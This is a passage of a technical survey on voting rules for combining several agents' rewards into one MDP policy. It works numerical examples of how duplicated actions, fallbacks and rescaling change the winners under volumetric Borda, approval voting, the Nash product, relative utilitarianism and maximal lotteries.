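$$1-1.2s^2+0.56s^3 \ \text{ (agents 1 and 2)}, \qquad 2.7s^2-1.71s^3 \ \text{ (agent 3)}.$$

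The Borda score is $2+0.3s^2-0.59s^3$, which is highest when $s$ is about 0.34. The winner used to always play $c$ and now plays it 34 per cent of the time. The return rises from 0.6 to 0.86 for agents 1 and 2 and falls from 0.9 to 0.31 for agent 3.

Read in reverse, the example shows that Borda violates contraction consistency. With four actions, one of the tied winners plays $a$ 66 per cent of the time, $c$ 34 per cent of the time and $a'$ never. If the designer deletes $a'$, this policy is still available, but Borda no longer chooses it. Deleting $a'$ takes nothing away from any agent, unlike withdrawing $b$ in the earlier example, which removed agent 3's favourite action.

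The other rules react differently:

| Rule | Winner with $a, b, c$ | Winner after duplicating $a$ |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | $a$ | $a$ |
| 0.9-approval | 50% $a$, 50% $c$ | 69% $a$, 31% $c$ |
| Borda | $c$ | 66% $a$, 34% $c$ |
| Max-quantile | 12% $a$, 88% $c$ | 36% $a$, 64% $c$ |
| Highest normalised sum | $c$ | $c$ |

In the last column, "$a$" means any split between $a$ and its duplicate. The two rules that don't use volumes are unaffected because they depend only on which returns are possible. Given the restaurant example, it is surprising that plurality is unaffected. In an ordinary election a voter has to pick one of the clones, but here each agent votes for every policy that maximizes its return. Agents 1 and 2 both vote for $a$, $a'$ and all mixtures of the two, so their votes do not split.

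This protection disappears if the copies differ slightly. Suppose agent 1 slightly prefers $a$ to $a'$, and agent 2 has the opposite preference. Then no policy is the favourite of both, and $a$, $a'$ and $b$ get one vote each. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) shows that near-clones, however close to exact, can also change the winner under any voting rule that follows the majority when there are two candidates. These rules include instant-runoff voting, Ranked Pairs and Schulze's rule, which are all immune to exact clones.

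### More copies

Adding one copy of $b$ or any number of copies of $c$ does not change the Borda winner. Adding larger numbers of copies of $a$ or $b$ can give one side almost everything.

| Copies of $a$ | Copies of $b$ | Borda winner | Agents 1 and 2 (each) | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $c$ | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1 | 66% $a$, 34% $c$ | 0.86 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 1 | 95% $a$, 5% $c$ | 0.98 | 0.04 |
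| 1 | 2 | $c$ | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 10 | 53% $c$, 47% $b$ | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 100 | 6% $c$, 94% $b$ | 0.04 | 0.99 |

With 100 copies of $b$, most random policies play copies of $b$ nearly all the time. Agents 1 and 2 then rank a policy that plays $c$ 6 per cent of the time above about 95 per cent of policies by volume, while agent 3 ranks it above about 59 per cent. Judged by these quantiles, the policy looks very good for agents 1 and 2, although it gives each of them a return of only 0.04.

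The ordinary Borda count has the same weakness. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) proves that if $x$ beats $y$, however large the margin, adding enough clones of $y$ makes $y$ win, provided at least one voter prefers $y$ to $x$. Under volumetric Borda, $b$ itself can never win this way, because it remains the worst policy for two agents and the best for one, so it always scores 1. But adding enough copies can bring the winner arbitrarily close to $b$.

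The copies don't have to be as good as the original. *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice* (Nehring, 2018) shows by example that adding enough suitable inefficient alternatives can make the Borda count choose any Pareto efficient one. Similarly, if each extra copy of $b$ were very slightly worse than $b$ for everyone, the volumes would hardly change, so the figures in the table would be almost the same, although no efficient policy would use the extra copies.

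The simplest case has one state and two agents with opposite interests. One wants action $a$, the other wants $b$, and the list contains one copy of $a$ and $k$ copies of $b$. If a policy plays $a$ with probability $p$, its quantile is $1-(1-p)^k$ for the first agent and $(1-p)^k$ for the second. These always add up to 1, so every policy has the same Borda score. The max-quantile rule, which makes the lowest quantile as high as possible, sets both to 1/2 and therefore plays $a$ with probability

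$$p = 1-2^{-1/k}.$$

This is 0.5 with one copy of $b$, 0.29 with two and 0.07 with ten. In each case both agents rank the chosen policy in the middle of the volume, so their quantiles are equal even when one agent's return is 0.07 and the other's is 0.93.

Chooi and colleagues use a similar case in a proof about the proportional veto core. Half the voters prefer one statement and half prefer another. If the tolerance is small enough, the core contains only the statement that has slightly more than half the probability in the distribution over alternatives. A small shift in the distribution therefore replaces that statement with the other one.

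### Volume of what?

Even with a fixed list of actions, the designer must decide which space to measure. In the guard problem from the earlier section, a uniform distribution over action probabilities differed from one over occupancy measures, and that difference can determine the outcome.

Suppose a guard starts at a post and at each step either stays or leaves for good. The discount factor is 0.9. One agent gets a reward of 1 for each step on which the guard stays, and the other gets 1 for every other step. If the guard stays with probability $x$ at each step, the first agent's return is

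$$r = \frac{0.1x}{1-0.9x},$$

and the second agent's is $1-r$. The occupancy polytope is a line segment on which $r$ runs evenly from 0 to 1. Since the agents have opposite interests, the max-quantile rule chooses the middle of whatever the designer measures.

Drawing policies "uniformly at random" can mean uniformly over occupancy measures or uniformly over action probabilities, and the two have different midpoints. For occupancy measures, the midpoint is $r = 1/2$, where the guard stays with probability 10/11 and so stays for ten steps on average before leaving. For action probabilities, the midpoint is $x = 1/2$, where the guard stays for one step on average and the first agent's return is 1/11.

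This example gives a reason to prefer occupancy measures. Suppose the guard decides twice as often, and the discount factor per decision rises to about 0.95 so that the discount over any given period stays the same. The compromise based on occupancy measures still gives each agent 1/2, but the one based on action probabilities now gives the first agent 0.05 instead of 0.09, only because the designer divided time more finely.

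The sampling method has to match the measure the designer picks. Choosing action probabilities at random in every state is an easy way to generate policies, but it does not sample the occupancy polytope uniformly. Alamdari and colleagues do not state how they drew the random policies they used to estimate their quantiles.

### Changes that make no difference

Some changes of description don't affect the shares or the quantiles. One is an invertible linear change of coordinates, such as recording frequencies in hours per week instead of fractions of the total, which multiplies all volumes by the same factor. Another is a change in which redundant coordinates the designer drops before measuring the volume.

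Adding a decision that no agent cares about and that affects nothing else also leaves the quantiles unchanged, if every policy visits its state equally often. Suppose the process spends half its time in a state with the actions $a$, $b$ and $c$ and the other half in a state where the policy picks the colour of a lamp. The polytope is then a product of two simplices, one for each state. Cutting the polytope at a given level of an agent's return divides only the first simplex, so the quantiles are those of the original triangle. This is also why two states were enough to calculate an agent's quantile in the hardness proof for approval voting.

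The lamp does matter if the policy controls how often it comes up. Suppose the guard who has left the post chooses between a red and a blue hat at every step, and neither agent cares which. The more time the guard spends away, the more the mixture of hats can vary, so the polytope changes from a segment to a triangle that is wide where the guard leaves early and narrows to a point where the guard never leaves. The middle of the triangle's area gives the first agent a return of 0.29 instead of 0.5, the same as if the designer had listed leaving twice. With ten hats, the return falls to 0.07.

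Both effects follow from one formula. If a state $s$ has $k$ interchangeable copies of an action $a$, merging them into one shows how many detailed policies lie behind each merged one. These policies fill a volume proportional to

$$d(s,a)^{k-1},$$

where $d(s,a)$ is the total frequency of the copies. Merged policies that use $a$ often therefore count for more. For the hats, all the actions in the state are copies of one another, so $d(s,a)$ is simply the frequency of the state.

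If leaving the post leads to several states with such idle choices, these factors multiply. Nine states with two hats each, visited in fixed proportions, have the same effect as one state with ten hats. A designer who models one part of the world in more detail than the rest may therefore favour the agents who want to spend time there, even if nobody cares about the added detail.

### Narrow and broad measures

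The same problem has come up in moral philosophy. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, consider how to act when unsure which moral theory is right. They treat the theories as voters, weight each by how likely it is to be true, and use the Borda count when the theories only rank the options.

In one example, a woman called Sophie can do nothing about a runaway train, flick a switch to divert it, or push a man in front of it. Flicking the switch beats doing nothing by 50 to 40. If she can flick the switch either left or right, with no moral difference between the two, doing nothing wins by 60 to 50.

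Their remedy is to give each option a size, and to score an option by the total size of the options above and below it instead of by their number. The three original options each have size 1/3. When flicking the switch is split into two options, each gets size 1/6, and the original winner wins again.

Volumetric Borda is still vulnerable even though it already uses a size, namely volume, because a duplicate action adds a dimension instead of dividing the existing volume. To apply the remedy in the three-action example, the designer would draw weights for $a$, $b$ and $c$ uniformly from the original triangle, then divide the weight on $a$ between $a$ and $a'$. The quantiles of $c$ would return to 0.6 and 0.9. But this works only if the designer knows that the triangle came first. If the list had contained both copies from the start, the designer could just as reasonably treat the tetrahedron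 as the original.

Sen distinguishes a narrow Borda count, which measures quantiles over the current list of actions, from a broad one, which measures them over a fixed reference set. All the calculations above use the narrow version, so their quantiles can change when an action is added or removed. Under the broad version, adding a duplicate changes no quantile.

The broad version gives weight to the agents' opinions of unavailable policies. It also requires somebody to choose the reference set, and changing that set can still alter the outcome. New actions can also fall outside the reference set's range. Suppose a new action is worth 1.2 to agents 1 and 2 and 0 to agent 3. In the original triangle, every return of 1 or more has a quantile of 1, so the rule ties the new action with $a$, although agents 1 and 2 prefer the new action and agent 3 is indifferent. The Borda score is then no longer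 strictly increasing in every return, and efficiency again depends on the tie-break.

MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer narrow measures, partly because nobody knows what share of all conceivable options ranks below a given one. This is less of a problem for an MDP, where the reference set can be an ordinary polytope. For the warehouse inspector, that set could include visits to all five warehouses even in a week when one is closed.

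They accept that narrow measures violate contraction consistency, and give an example in which a manager chooses between three job candidates. Candidate C wins the Borda count, but B wins if A is no longer available. They doubt that such reversals would let others exploit the manager through a series of trades. They also respond to the objection that the reversals encourage tactical voting, replying that moral theories cannot lie about their rankings. This reply does not apply to policy aggregation, because the voters are people and a person also decides which options are listed.

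### Merging or reweighting the copies

Another option, which needs no outside reference set, is to measure volume in the set of possible returns instead of the set of policies. In the three-action example, this set is the triangle plotted in the first section, and duplicating $a$ does not change it. The guard's hats do not change the set of possible returns either, since they affect nobody's return.

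This method fails if the copies differ even slightly. If agent 2 valued $a'$ at 1.001 instead of 1, the set of possible returns would gain a third dimension. The set would be very thin in that dimension, but volume shares don't depend on thickness, so the quantile of $c$ for agent 1 would fall from 0.6 to 0.36. Under the usual method, adding an exact duplicate action changes the quantile by the same amount.

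Nehring modifies Borda by weighting the alternatives against which each action is compared. One version weights each alternative by the share of voters who rank it first, so inefficient alternatives get no weight and clones can split the weight of the original. Among the three actions, $a$ gets a weight of 2/3, $b$ gets 1/3 and $c$ gets 0. If comparing an action with itself counts as half a win, $a$ scores 1.67, $c$ 1.33 and $b$ 1.17. Adding a duplicate of $a$ changes none of these scores. However, the rule chooses $a$ whether agent 3 values $c$ at 0.9 or 0.1, so it ignores the information about strength of preference that made volumes attractive.

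In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) study how near-duplicate responses affect a single reward function fitted to people's comparisons of chatbot responses. Fitting such a function ranks responses much as Borda does. They prove that the standard method is not robust, because adding near-copies of a response can change the fitted rewards substantially. Their alternative gives less weight to responses that resemble many others, and they prove that it is robust if similar responses have similar rewards for every person.

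They also tested both methods on answers to a single prompt, with language models supplying the answers and the preferences. Adding near-copies of answers changed the standard method's rewards significantly more than the other method's. This result agrees with the theorem, but it comes from a small test with simulated voters.

Adapting this approach to policies would require a measure of similarity between actions. For text, Procaccia and colleagues suggest using the distance between numerical representations of the responses. For actions, the designer could compare which states they lead to and how the agents value them. Such a measure can make the result change gradually as two actions become more alike, but the designer still has to decide how close two actions must be to count as similar.

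### Who controls the list

Hall and colleagues warn that, without IIA, an agent or the designer can change the ranking of two outcomes by adding, removing or altering others. Under volumetric rules, whoever defines the states and actions is best placed to do this, and can do it without falsifying anyone's rewards or changing the voting rule. For example, listing a visit to one warehouse as two actions, by van and on foot, could change the result.

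Adding copies of an action is also an easy manipulation to get right. In all the volumetric examples above, the extra copies either help the agents who like that action best or make no difference, so someone who wants to favour those agents does not need to know what the others want. In an ordinary plurality election, by contrast, a clone can hurt the candidate it copies, as the Chinese restaurant's supporters found.

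Intent would also be hard to prove, because real action lists contain near-duplicates for innocent reasons. For instance, if a machine's speed can vary continuously, the designer has to pick a finite number of settings, and a grid that is finer at high speeds puts more volume there. Fixing the list before anyone reports their preferences would make deliberate manipulation harder but would not remove accidental bias.

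Independence of clones is not always desirable. Chooi and colleagues imagine a language model that writes 99 neutral statements and one statement that insults a minority. If voters regard the neutral statements as interchangeable, a clone-proof rule in effect treats the choice as one between two alternatives, so the insult wins if a slight majority favours it. If the 99 statements count separately, the insult is a rare exception that the minority can veto. Because the number of copies then carries information about what is normal, Chooi and colleagues want a distribution over alternatives that the voters broadly accept.

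How far this defence applies to policies depends on where the actions come from. The frequency of a statement in a model's output may reflect how reasonable people would find it, but the number of entries for an action in an MDP usually reflects how an engineer described the controls. That number would have a comparable meaning if, for example, the agents had agreed to use a policy drawn at random from that particular polytope whenever they failed to reach a decision. An agent's quantile for the chosen policy would then be the probability that the policy is at least as good for that agent as the fallback.

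## What can be given up to keep some form of independence

Fixing the list of actions in advance stops people from manipulating the vote by adding copies of actions, but the group's ranking of two policies can still depend on the other policies. By Mongin's theorem, a rule with full independence must have a dictator if it is also affine invariant, satisfies the strong Pareto condition, and ranks all policies completely and transitively for any linear returns. A designer who gives up one of these conditions other than Pareto, or accepts a weaker form of independence, can treat the agents equally.

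### Comparing rewards between agents

Affine invariance rules out any comparison of rewards between agents. Hall and colleagues relax it gradually. They start from the more permissive, numerical version of IIA, which, together with the weak Pareto principle and continuity, implies that a single function of the agents' returns determines the whole ranking.

The functions that qualify depend on which comparisons between agents the designer trusts. Any change to the numbers that preserves the trusted comparisons must leave the ranking unchanged. Hall and colleagues state their results in terms of costs, and the table below restates them in terms of returns.

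| What the designer can compare across agents | Changes that must not affect the ranking | Rule | Winner in the three-action example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels: who is worse off | The same increasing transformation for everyone | Highest minimum return (maximin) | 23% $a$, 77% $c$ |
| Differences: who gains more | A common factor, separate constants | Highest weighted sum | $c$, with equal weights |
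| Levels and differences | A common factor and a common constant | Mean return, adjusted for inequality | $c$ or the maximin policy |
| Nothing | Separate factors and constants | Dictatorship | $a$ or $b$ |

Anonymity makes the weights in the sum equal. In the first row, the conditions alone would also allow a rule based only on the best-off agent, or only on the median one. To single out maximin, Hall and colleagues add an equity requirement that a transfer from a better-off agent to a worse-off one never makes things worse, provided it preserves their order and affects nobody else.

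Under either rule, comparing agents' rewards without a basis for doing so can distort the choice of policy. The sum gives more influence to agents with numerically large rewards, whereas maximin favours those with small ones. If agent 1's rewards are halved, the maximin policy plays $c$ 45 per cent of the time instead of 77 per cent, and agent 1's return on its original scale rises from 0.69 to 0.82. Adding a constant to an agent's rewards can also change the maximin policy, though it doesn't change which policy the sum selects. Adding 1 to all of agent 3's rewards makes $a$ the maximin policy, because $a$ now gives everyone a return of 1, although it is still agent 3's worst action.

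If both levels and differences are comparable, the designer can combine the two rules, for example by maximising

$$(1-\gamma)\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_i J_i(\pi) + \gamma \min_i J_i(\pi),$$

with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. This looks like a gradual compromise, but on a polytope it can switch abruptly. In the three-action example, $c$ wins for any $\gamma$ below 1/13 and the maximin policy wins for any $\gamma$ above it.

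Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, study another family of compromises, the $p$-means:

$$\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i J_i(\pi)^p\right)^{1/p}.$$

At $p=1$ this is the average return. It becomes the geometric mean as $p$ falls to 0 and the minimum as $p \to -\infty$. In the three-action example, the choice of $p$ matters little. The winning policy plays $c$ 77 per cent of the time under the minimum, 83 per cent at $p=0$, and always once $p$ exceeds about 0.71.

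Kim and colleagues warn that in larger problems a small change in $p$ can lead to a very different policy. They therefore compute a short list of policies that contains, for every $p$ up to 1, at least one that achieves a chosen fraction of the best possible value. Their bound on the list's length depends on that fraction and on the ratio between the highest and lowest possible rewards, and does not grow with the number of states or agents. For a health programme that must decide which participants to contact, three policies were enough for a fraction of 60 per cent. People still make the ethical choice, and they can see what each policy would do for each group. The method still requires the agents' rewards to be on a common scale.

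### A fixed fallback

If nothing is comparable across agents, a designer can avoid dictatorship by letting the ranking of two policies depend on one further outcome, which stays fixed. Hall and colleagues call this condition partial independence. With $\pi_0$ as the fallback, it leads to the Nash product

$$\prod_i \bigl(J_i(\pi)-J_i(\pi_0)\bigr)^{c_i},$$

named after Nash's bargaining solution. Anonymity makes the exponents $c_i$ equal. Without it, they can reflect entitlements, investment shares or the number of people an agent represents.

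The product is affine invariant. Doubling agent 1's rewards multiplies every policy's product by the same factor, and any constant added to an agent's rewards cancels when the fallback's return is subtracted. Alamdari and colleagues list Nash welfare among the rules that are sensitive to affine transformations, which is true of a product of raw returns. Without the subtraction, adding 1 to agent 3's rewards would reduce the weight on $c$ from 83 to 9 per cent.

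Suppose the fallback in the three-action example is to do nothing, which every agent values at 0. The Nash product is highest when the policy plays $c$ five-sixths of the time and $a$ otherwise, which gives the agents 0.67, 0.67 and 0.75. Switching to $c$ would lower the first two agents' gains by 10 per cent each and raise agent 3's by 20 per cent. Switching to $a$ would raise the first two by 50 per cent each and lower agent 3's by 100 per cent. In both cases the percentage changes add up to zero. When the exponents are equal, the percentage changes from switching from the winning policy to any other never add up to more than zero. The rule therefore compares proportional gains with proportional losses, which is meaningful even when the agents' values are in different units.

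Hall and colleagues show how far the rules can diverge, using the example of a server that streams video to three users and must divide its transmitting power among them. Maximising the sum gives all the power to the users who can turn it into frames most efficiently. Maximin favours equal frame rates, however inefficient that is. Maximising the Nash product divides the power equally, as long as no user has reached the maximum frame rate.

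Arrow's version of IIA still fails. With the do-nothing fallback, $c$ has a product of 0.324 and an equal mix of $a$ and $c$ has 0.288. If agents 1 and 2 valued $c$ at 0.5 instead of 0.6, the products would be 0.225 and 0.253. The order reverses even though every agent still ranks the two policies the same way, because their values relative to the fallback have changed.

The choice of fallback therefore needs as much justification as a choice of scale would. If the fallback were a policy that plays $a$ 80 per cent of the time and $b$ otherwise, it would give the first two agents a return of 0.8 each and agent 3 a return of 0.2. The winning policy would then play $c$ only 31 per cent of the time, and agent 3's return would fall from 0.75 to 0.28.

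This fallback also creates a problem. Action $b$ makes agents 1 and 2 worse off than the fallback by 0.8 each and agent 3 better off by 0.8. Since two negative numbers have a positive product, $b$ would get the highest score. The designer must either exclude policies that leave somebody below the fallback or, as Hall and colleagues do, use a fallback that is worse for everyone than any other feasible outcome. Many engineered systems have an obvious fallback of this kind, such as minimal service or the system's state after a failure.

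The Nash product tolerates certain errors in the estimated rewards. Hall and colleagues show that it ranks outcomes correctly if each agent's estimated gain over the fallback is proportional to the true gain, even if the proportion differs between agents. It also works if all the estimates are the true gains raised to the same power, for example squared. A sum generally requires estimates that are correct up to one common scaling factor and a separate additive constant for each agent.

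The Nash product gives up group-level expected utility. Suppose two agents have opposite interests, and each gets 1 from its favourite action and 0 from the other's. If the fallback is worth 0 to both, the rule selects playing each action half the time and ranks this mixture above either action alone. A group that followed expected utility could not prefer a mixture to both of its parts. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* treats this as a reason to reject the Nash solution, and shows that the same objection applies to any bargaining solution that is efficient and treats symmetric agents equally. But the alternative, a sum of returns, gives the same score here to sharing the time equally and to giving all of it to one agent, so a designer who wants equal agents to share has a reason to accept the violation.

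### Ignoring only what is redundant

Relative utilitarianism, which maximises the sum of returns on the 0-to-1 scale, keeps both affine invariance and expected utility but gives up part of IIA. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, explains why that part may not be worth keeping. Suppose two agents value three options at (1, 0), (0, 1) and $(v, v)$. Arrow's condition requires the group to rank the options the same way for every $v$ between 0 and 1, because neither agent's ranking changes. But it seems reasonable for the third option to come last when $v$ is close to 0 and first when it is close to 1.

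Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens proposed a weaker condition in 1999, called independence of redundant alternatives. An alternative is redundant if some lottery over the remaining ones is exactly as good for every agent. If the agents' preferences change only with respect to redundant alternatives, and these stay redundant, the group's ranking of the others must not change. Relative utilitarianism satisfies this because a redundant alternative makes no new combination of returns possible, so each agent's best and worst returns, which determine the rescaling, stay the same.

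An exact duplicate of an action is redundant, but an action that resembles no other on the list can also be redundant. Suppose a new action in the three-action example is worth 0.8 to agents 1 and 2 and 0.45 to agent 3, the same as tossing a coin between $a$ and $c$. The normalised sum for $c$ stays at 2.1, and $c$ still wins. But under volumetric Borda, the quantiles of $c$ change from 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9 to 0.45, 0.45 and 0.98, so its score falls from 2.1 to 1.88, below $a$'s score of 2.

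An alternative that is not redundant can still reverse the ranking of two others, or the agents' strength of preference can do so directly. Brandl and Brandt give an example with two agents and three alternatives. The first agent values the alternatives at 1, 0 and 0, and the second at 1/3, 1 and 0, so the first alternative beats the second by 4/3 to 1. If the first agent's value for the second alternative rises from 0 to 1/2, the second alternative wins by 3/2 to 4/3, although both agents still rank the two as before. The weaker condition permits this reversal because the third alternative, which gives both agents 0, is not redundant. Comparison with it shows how large the first agent's preference between the other two is relative to the rest of its scale.

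Brandl derives the rule in steps that show what each axiom contributes. Under one axiom, if the group is indifferent between two options, and an agent who was indifferent between all options comes to prefer one of those two, the group must prefer it too. With continuity and two minor conditions, this implies that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the agents' utilities, where each agent's weight depends only on its own preferences. Independence of redundant alternatives then makes each agent's weight the same whatever its preferences, and anonymity makes all the weights equal.

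Brandl's version also covers agents who disagree about probabilities, in which case the group averages their beliefs. Agents in an MDP normally share one set of transition probabilities. If they did not, even a unanimous preference could be misleading, because two people may both favour a gamble only because each expects to win it. Brandl's axiom therefore applies only where the relevant beliefs agree.

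Relative utilitarianism also takes little computation. It needs two linear programs per agent to find that agent's best and worst returns, and one more to find the winning policy. Ten agents therefore need 21 linear programs and no volume estimates.

### Which alternatives set the scale

The 0-to-1 scale depends on either the alternatives currently available or all those that could ever arise. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* traces this choice to two conditions in Arrow's framework. One is independence of infeasible alternatives, applied to the group's ranking. The other, which Arrow assumed implicitly, is that removing alternatives does not change the ranking of the rest. No anonymous rule that satisfies the strong Pareto condition and ranks lotteries by expected utility can satisfy both.

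The paper argues that both conditions exclude relevant information. In an example by David Pearce, four out of five children prefer an outcome that gives them 1,001 toys instead of 1,000, but in which the fifth child dies. The children's rankings of these two outcomes favour the extra toys, and only comparisons with other outcomes, such as one in which a different child dies, show how little the majority has at stake. Sen illustrates the other condition with a polite guest who may leave the last apple in the bowl but take one if there are two.

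Relaxing either condition slightly leads to a version of relative utilitarianism. Both relaxed conditions still require some independence from "comparable" options. An option is comparable if each agent likes some lottery over the other options equally well. Unlike with redundancy, this lottery may differ between agents. If removing comparable options must not change the ranking but removing others may, the only possible rule rescales returns over the available options. If the ranking may depend on unavailable options, but not on preferences over comparable ones, the only possible rule rescales returns over all conceivable options.

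The two versions give different winners when the designer withdraws $b$ from the three-action example. As with narrow and broad Borda, $a$ wins if the scale covers only the remaining actions, and $c$ wins if it still includes $b$. The paper recommends the first version for bargaining, where options that nobody would agree to should not matter. It recommends the second for policymakers who face a sequence of yes-or-no decisions and want them to be consistent.

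These results need the stronger notion of comparability, because other rules also satisfy the axioms when redundancy replaces it. One such rule adds 1 to each agent's normalised utility, finds the lottery that maximises the product of these sums, and uses the sums at that lottery as the agents' weights. In the three-action example, it gives agents 1 and 2 a weight of 1.63 each and agent 3 a weight of 1.83. Dhillon and Mertens, and Brandl, use other axioms to exclude such rules.

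The uniqueness results hold if there are at least $2n+4$ possible alternatives for $n$ agents, so ten for three agents. They also assume that agents can assign any values to the alternatives, which is not always possible for deterministic policies. For example, a process might spend half its time in each of two states, whatever the policy does, and offer the actions "left" and "right" in both. The returns of always going left and always going right must then add up to the same total as the returns of the two policies that go left in one state and right in the other. Relative utilitarianism still satisfies the axioms in such a process, but the theorems do not establish whether other rules do too.

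The rescaling removes any real difference in stakes. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* considers a monopolist who can charge students \$20 and adults \$35, or charge everyone \$30. The single price lowers the students' total surplus (the difference between what buyers would have paid and what they do pay) from \$10,000 to \$2,500, and raises the adults' from \$61,250 to \$80,000. In money, the single price is better for consumers overall. On scales that run from no surplus to the surplus at a price of zero, the students fall from 0.25 to 0.06 and the adults rise from 0.25 to 0.33. Relative utilitarianism therefore favours separate prices unless students make up less than about 29 per cent of the population. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether a dollar means the same to both groups, which is the comparison the rule was designed to avoid.

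### Giving up transitivity

Brandl and Brandt keep IIA and the strong Pareto condition and drop transitivity. Their rule, pairwise utilitarianism, compares two lotteries $p$ and $q$ over a finite list of alternatives by drawing one alternative from each, along with a random agent. The group prefers $p$ if the agent is more likely to prefer the alternative drawn from $p$ than the one drawn from $q$. In symbols, $p$ is preferred if

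$$\sum_{x,y} p(x)\,q(y)\,(n_{xy}-n_{yx}) > 0,$$

where $n_{xy}$ is the number of agents who prefer $x$ to $y$. A maximal lottery is one to which the group prefers no other lottery. At least one always exists, even if the majority's preferences form a cycle, and linear programming can find it.

In one example, 100 delegates vote on four budget proposals. Proposal A beats B by 40 votes, B beats C by 10, and C beats A by 10, so each of these three loses to another. D beats B by 10 votes and loses to both A and C by 80. The maximal lottery puts weights of 1/6 on A, 1/6 on B and 2/3 on C. Its expected margin is zero against A, B and C, and positive against D. Since money can be divided, the delegates can use the weights as budget shares instead of probabilities.

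If someone withdraws D, the same mixture still wins. Maximal lotteries satisfy contraction consistency because an unbeaten lottery stays unbeaten when it has fewer rivals. Nobody can manipulate the outcome by adding near-copies of an existing proposal, provided that each voter ranks the copies the same way against every other proposal.

*Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to choose between AI models for a given prompt or task. In its game, two players each choose a probability distribution over the models, and each tries to have the model drawn from their distribution preferred by more people. The equilibrium strategy is a maximal lottery, and the models it gives positive probability count as the winners. The method suits this problem because the list of models is finite.

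Brandl and Brandt prove that pairwise utilitarianism is the only anonymous rule that satisfies their form of IIA and the strong Pareto condition, given at least five alternatives and a sufficiently varied set of possible preferences. However, the agents must prefer whichever of two lotteries is more likely to produce the better result. Such preferences can be cyclic even for one person. Suppose someone ranks four prizes from first to fourth. Lottery $p$ always gives the third prize, $q$ gives the first with probability 0.4 and the fourth otherwise, and $r$ gives the second with probability 0.6 and the fourth otherwise. Then $p$ beats $q$ 60 per cent of the time, $q$ beats $r$ 40 per cent of the time and loses 36 per cent, and $r$ beats $p$ 60 per cent of the time.

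Agents who care about expected return do not judge policies in this way. Agent 3 values $c$ at 0.9 and an even lottery between $a$ and $b$ at 0.5. Under pairwise comparison it would have to be indifferent between them, because $c$ is better than one of the two actions and worse than the other. Applying the rule to expected-return agents can violate the Pareto condition. Suppose three policies give two agents returns of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.9, 0.9). The agents disagree about every pair of policies, so every majority comparison is a tie and every lottery is maximal. An even mixture of the first two policies is therefore among the winners, although it gives each agent 0.5 and the third policy gives each 0.9.

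In the original three-action example, $a$ beats both other actions by two votes to one. The maximal lottery always plays $a$, whether agent 3 values $c$ at 0.9 or at 0.1.

A second obstacle arises when there is more than one state. Brandl and Brandt's lotteries form a simplex, so each lottery is a unique mixture of the pure alternatives. Most occupancy polytopes are not simplices, and the same occupancy measure can come from several mixtures of deterministic policies.

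In the process with two equally frequent states, suppose an agent gets a reward of 4 for going right in the first state, 2 for going right in the second, and nothing for going left. The four deterministic policies then have these returns:

| First state | Second state | Return |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | 3 |
| right | left | 2 |
| left | right | 1 |
| left | left | 0 |

An equal mixture of the top and bottom policies has the same occupancy measure as an equal mixture of the middle two, and both return 1.5. Against the policy that returns 2, the first mixture wins half the time and loses half the time, so it ties overall. The second ties half the time and loses half the time, so it loses overall. A rule for policies cannot allow these two different results, because the occupancy measure is the same.

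A designer could avoid the contradiction by drawing up a short list of policies, having the agents vote on them, and selecting one policy at random before the process starts. The independence that Brandl and Brandt prove would then apply to the list, but the agents would still have to judge lotteries by pairwise comparison.

### Two levels of preference

Brandl and Brandt show that when agents follow expected utility, the group can satisfy IIA, the strong Pareto condition and anonymity only if preferences are dichotomous, meaning that each agent divides the alternatives into good ones, worth 1, and bad ones, worth 0. Adding up these utilities amounts to approval voting, which satisfies all three conditions. They also show that with at least four alternatives, approval voting is the only rule that does so if the group's ranking also follows expected utility.

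IIA holds because preferences with only two levels cannot vary in strength. An agent who prefers $x$ to $y$ must value $x$ at 1 and $y$ at 0. The difference in the scores of $x$ and $y$ is therefore the number of agents who prefer $x$ minus the number who prefer $y$, regardless of how agents value any other alternative. For the same reason, the result agrees with majority rule, which never produces cycles when preferences are dichotomous.

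If the agents in the three-action example regarded every action worth at least 0.5 as good and the rest as bad, $c$ would win with three approvals. If the threshold were 0.7, $a$ would win with two. However, strictly dichotomous preferences require the agents to be truly indifferent between all the good alternatives, not just to report richer preferences in a simplified way.

This requirement is even more demanding with several states, because an agent must value every deterministic policy at either 0 or 1. In the process with two equally frequent states, an agent who gets 1 for going right in either state can have a return of 0, 1/2 or 1, depending on the policy. Only an agent who cares about at most one of the states meets the requirement. In the warehouse problem, someone who wants few incidents at two warehouses would normally have many levels of satisfaction.

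The $\alpha$-approval rule of Alamdari and colleagues also collects yes-or-no ballots, but it derives them from agents' many-level preferences using a cutoff that depends on the whole polytope, so it lacks the independence of approval voting. Under 0.9-approval, $b$ and $c$ tie in the three-action example, since agent 3 approves both and the others approve neither. If agent 3's value for $c$ falls to 0.85, $c$ loses its only approval and $b$ wins against it. If instead agents 1 and 2 value $c$ at 0.95, they also approve $c$, which then beats $b$ by three to one. No agent's ranking of $b$ and $c$ changes across the three cases.

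The group's ranking does not follow expected utility either. Action $a$ has two approvals and $c$ has one, so if the agents' preferences were truly dichotomous, an equal mixture of the two actions would score 1.5. Under 0.9-approval the mixture scores 2, because it just meets the threshold for agents 1 and 2.

Independence can be partly recovered if each agent names an acceptable return in advance, as in the approach of Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues. The comparison of two policies then depends only on their returns and the acceptable returns, so adding or removing other policies cannot affect it. The comparison is also affine invariant if each agent's acceptable return is rescaled along with its rewards. The acceptable return has the same function as the fallback in the Nash product, and a demanding acceptable return can change the result just as a favourable fallback can.

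## Protection for minorities, and what experiments show

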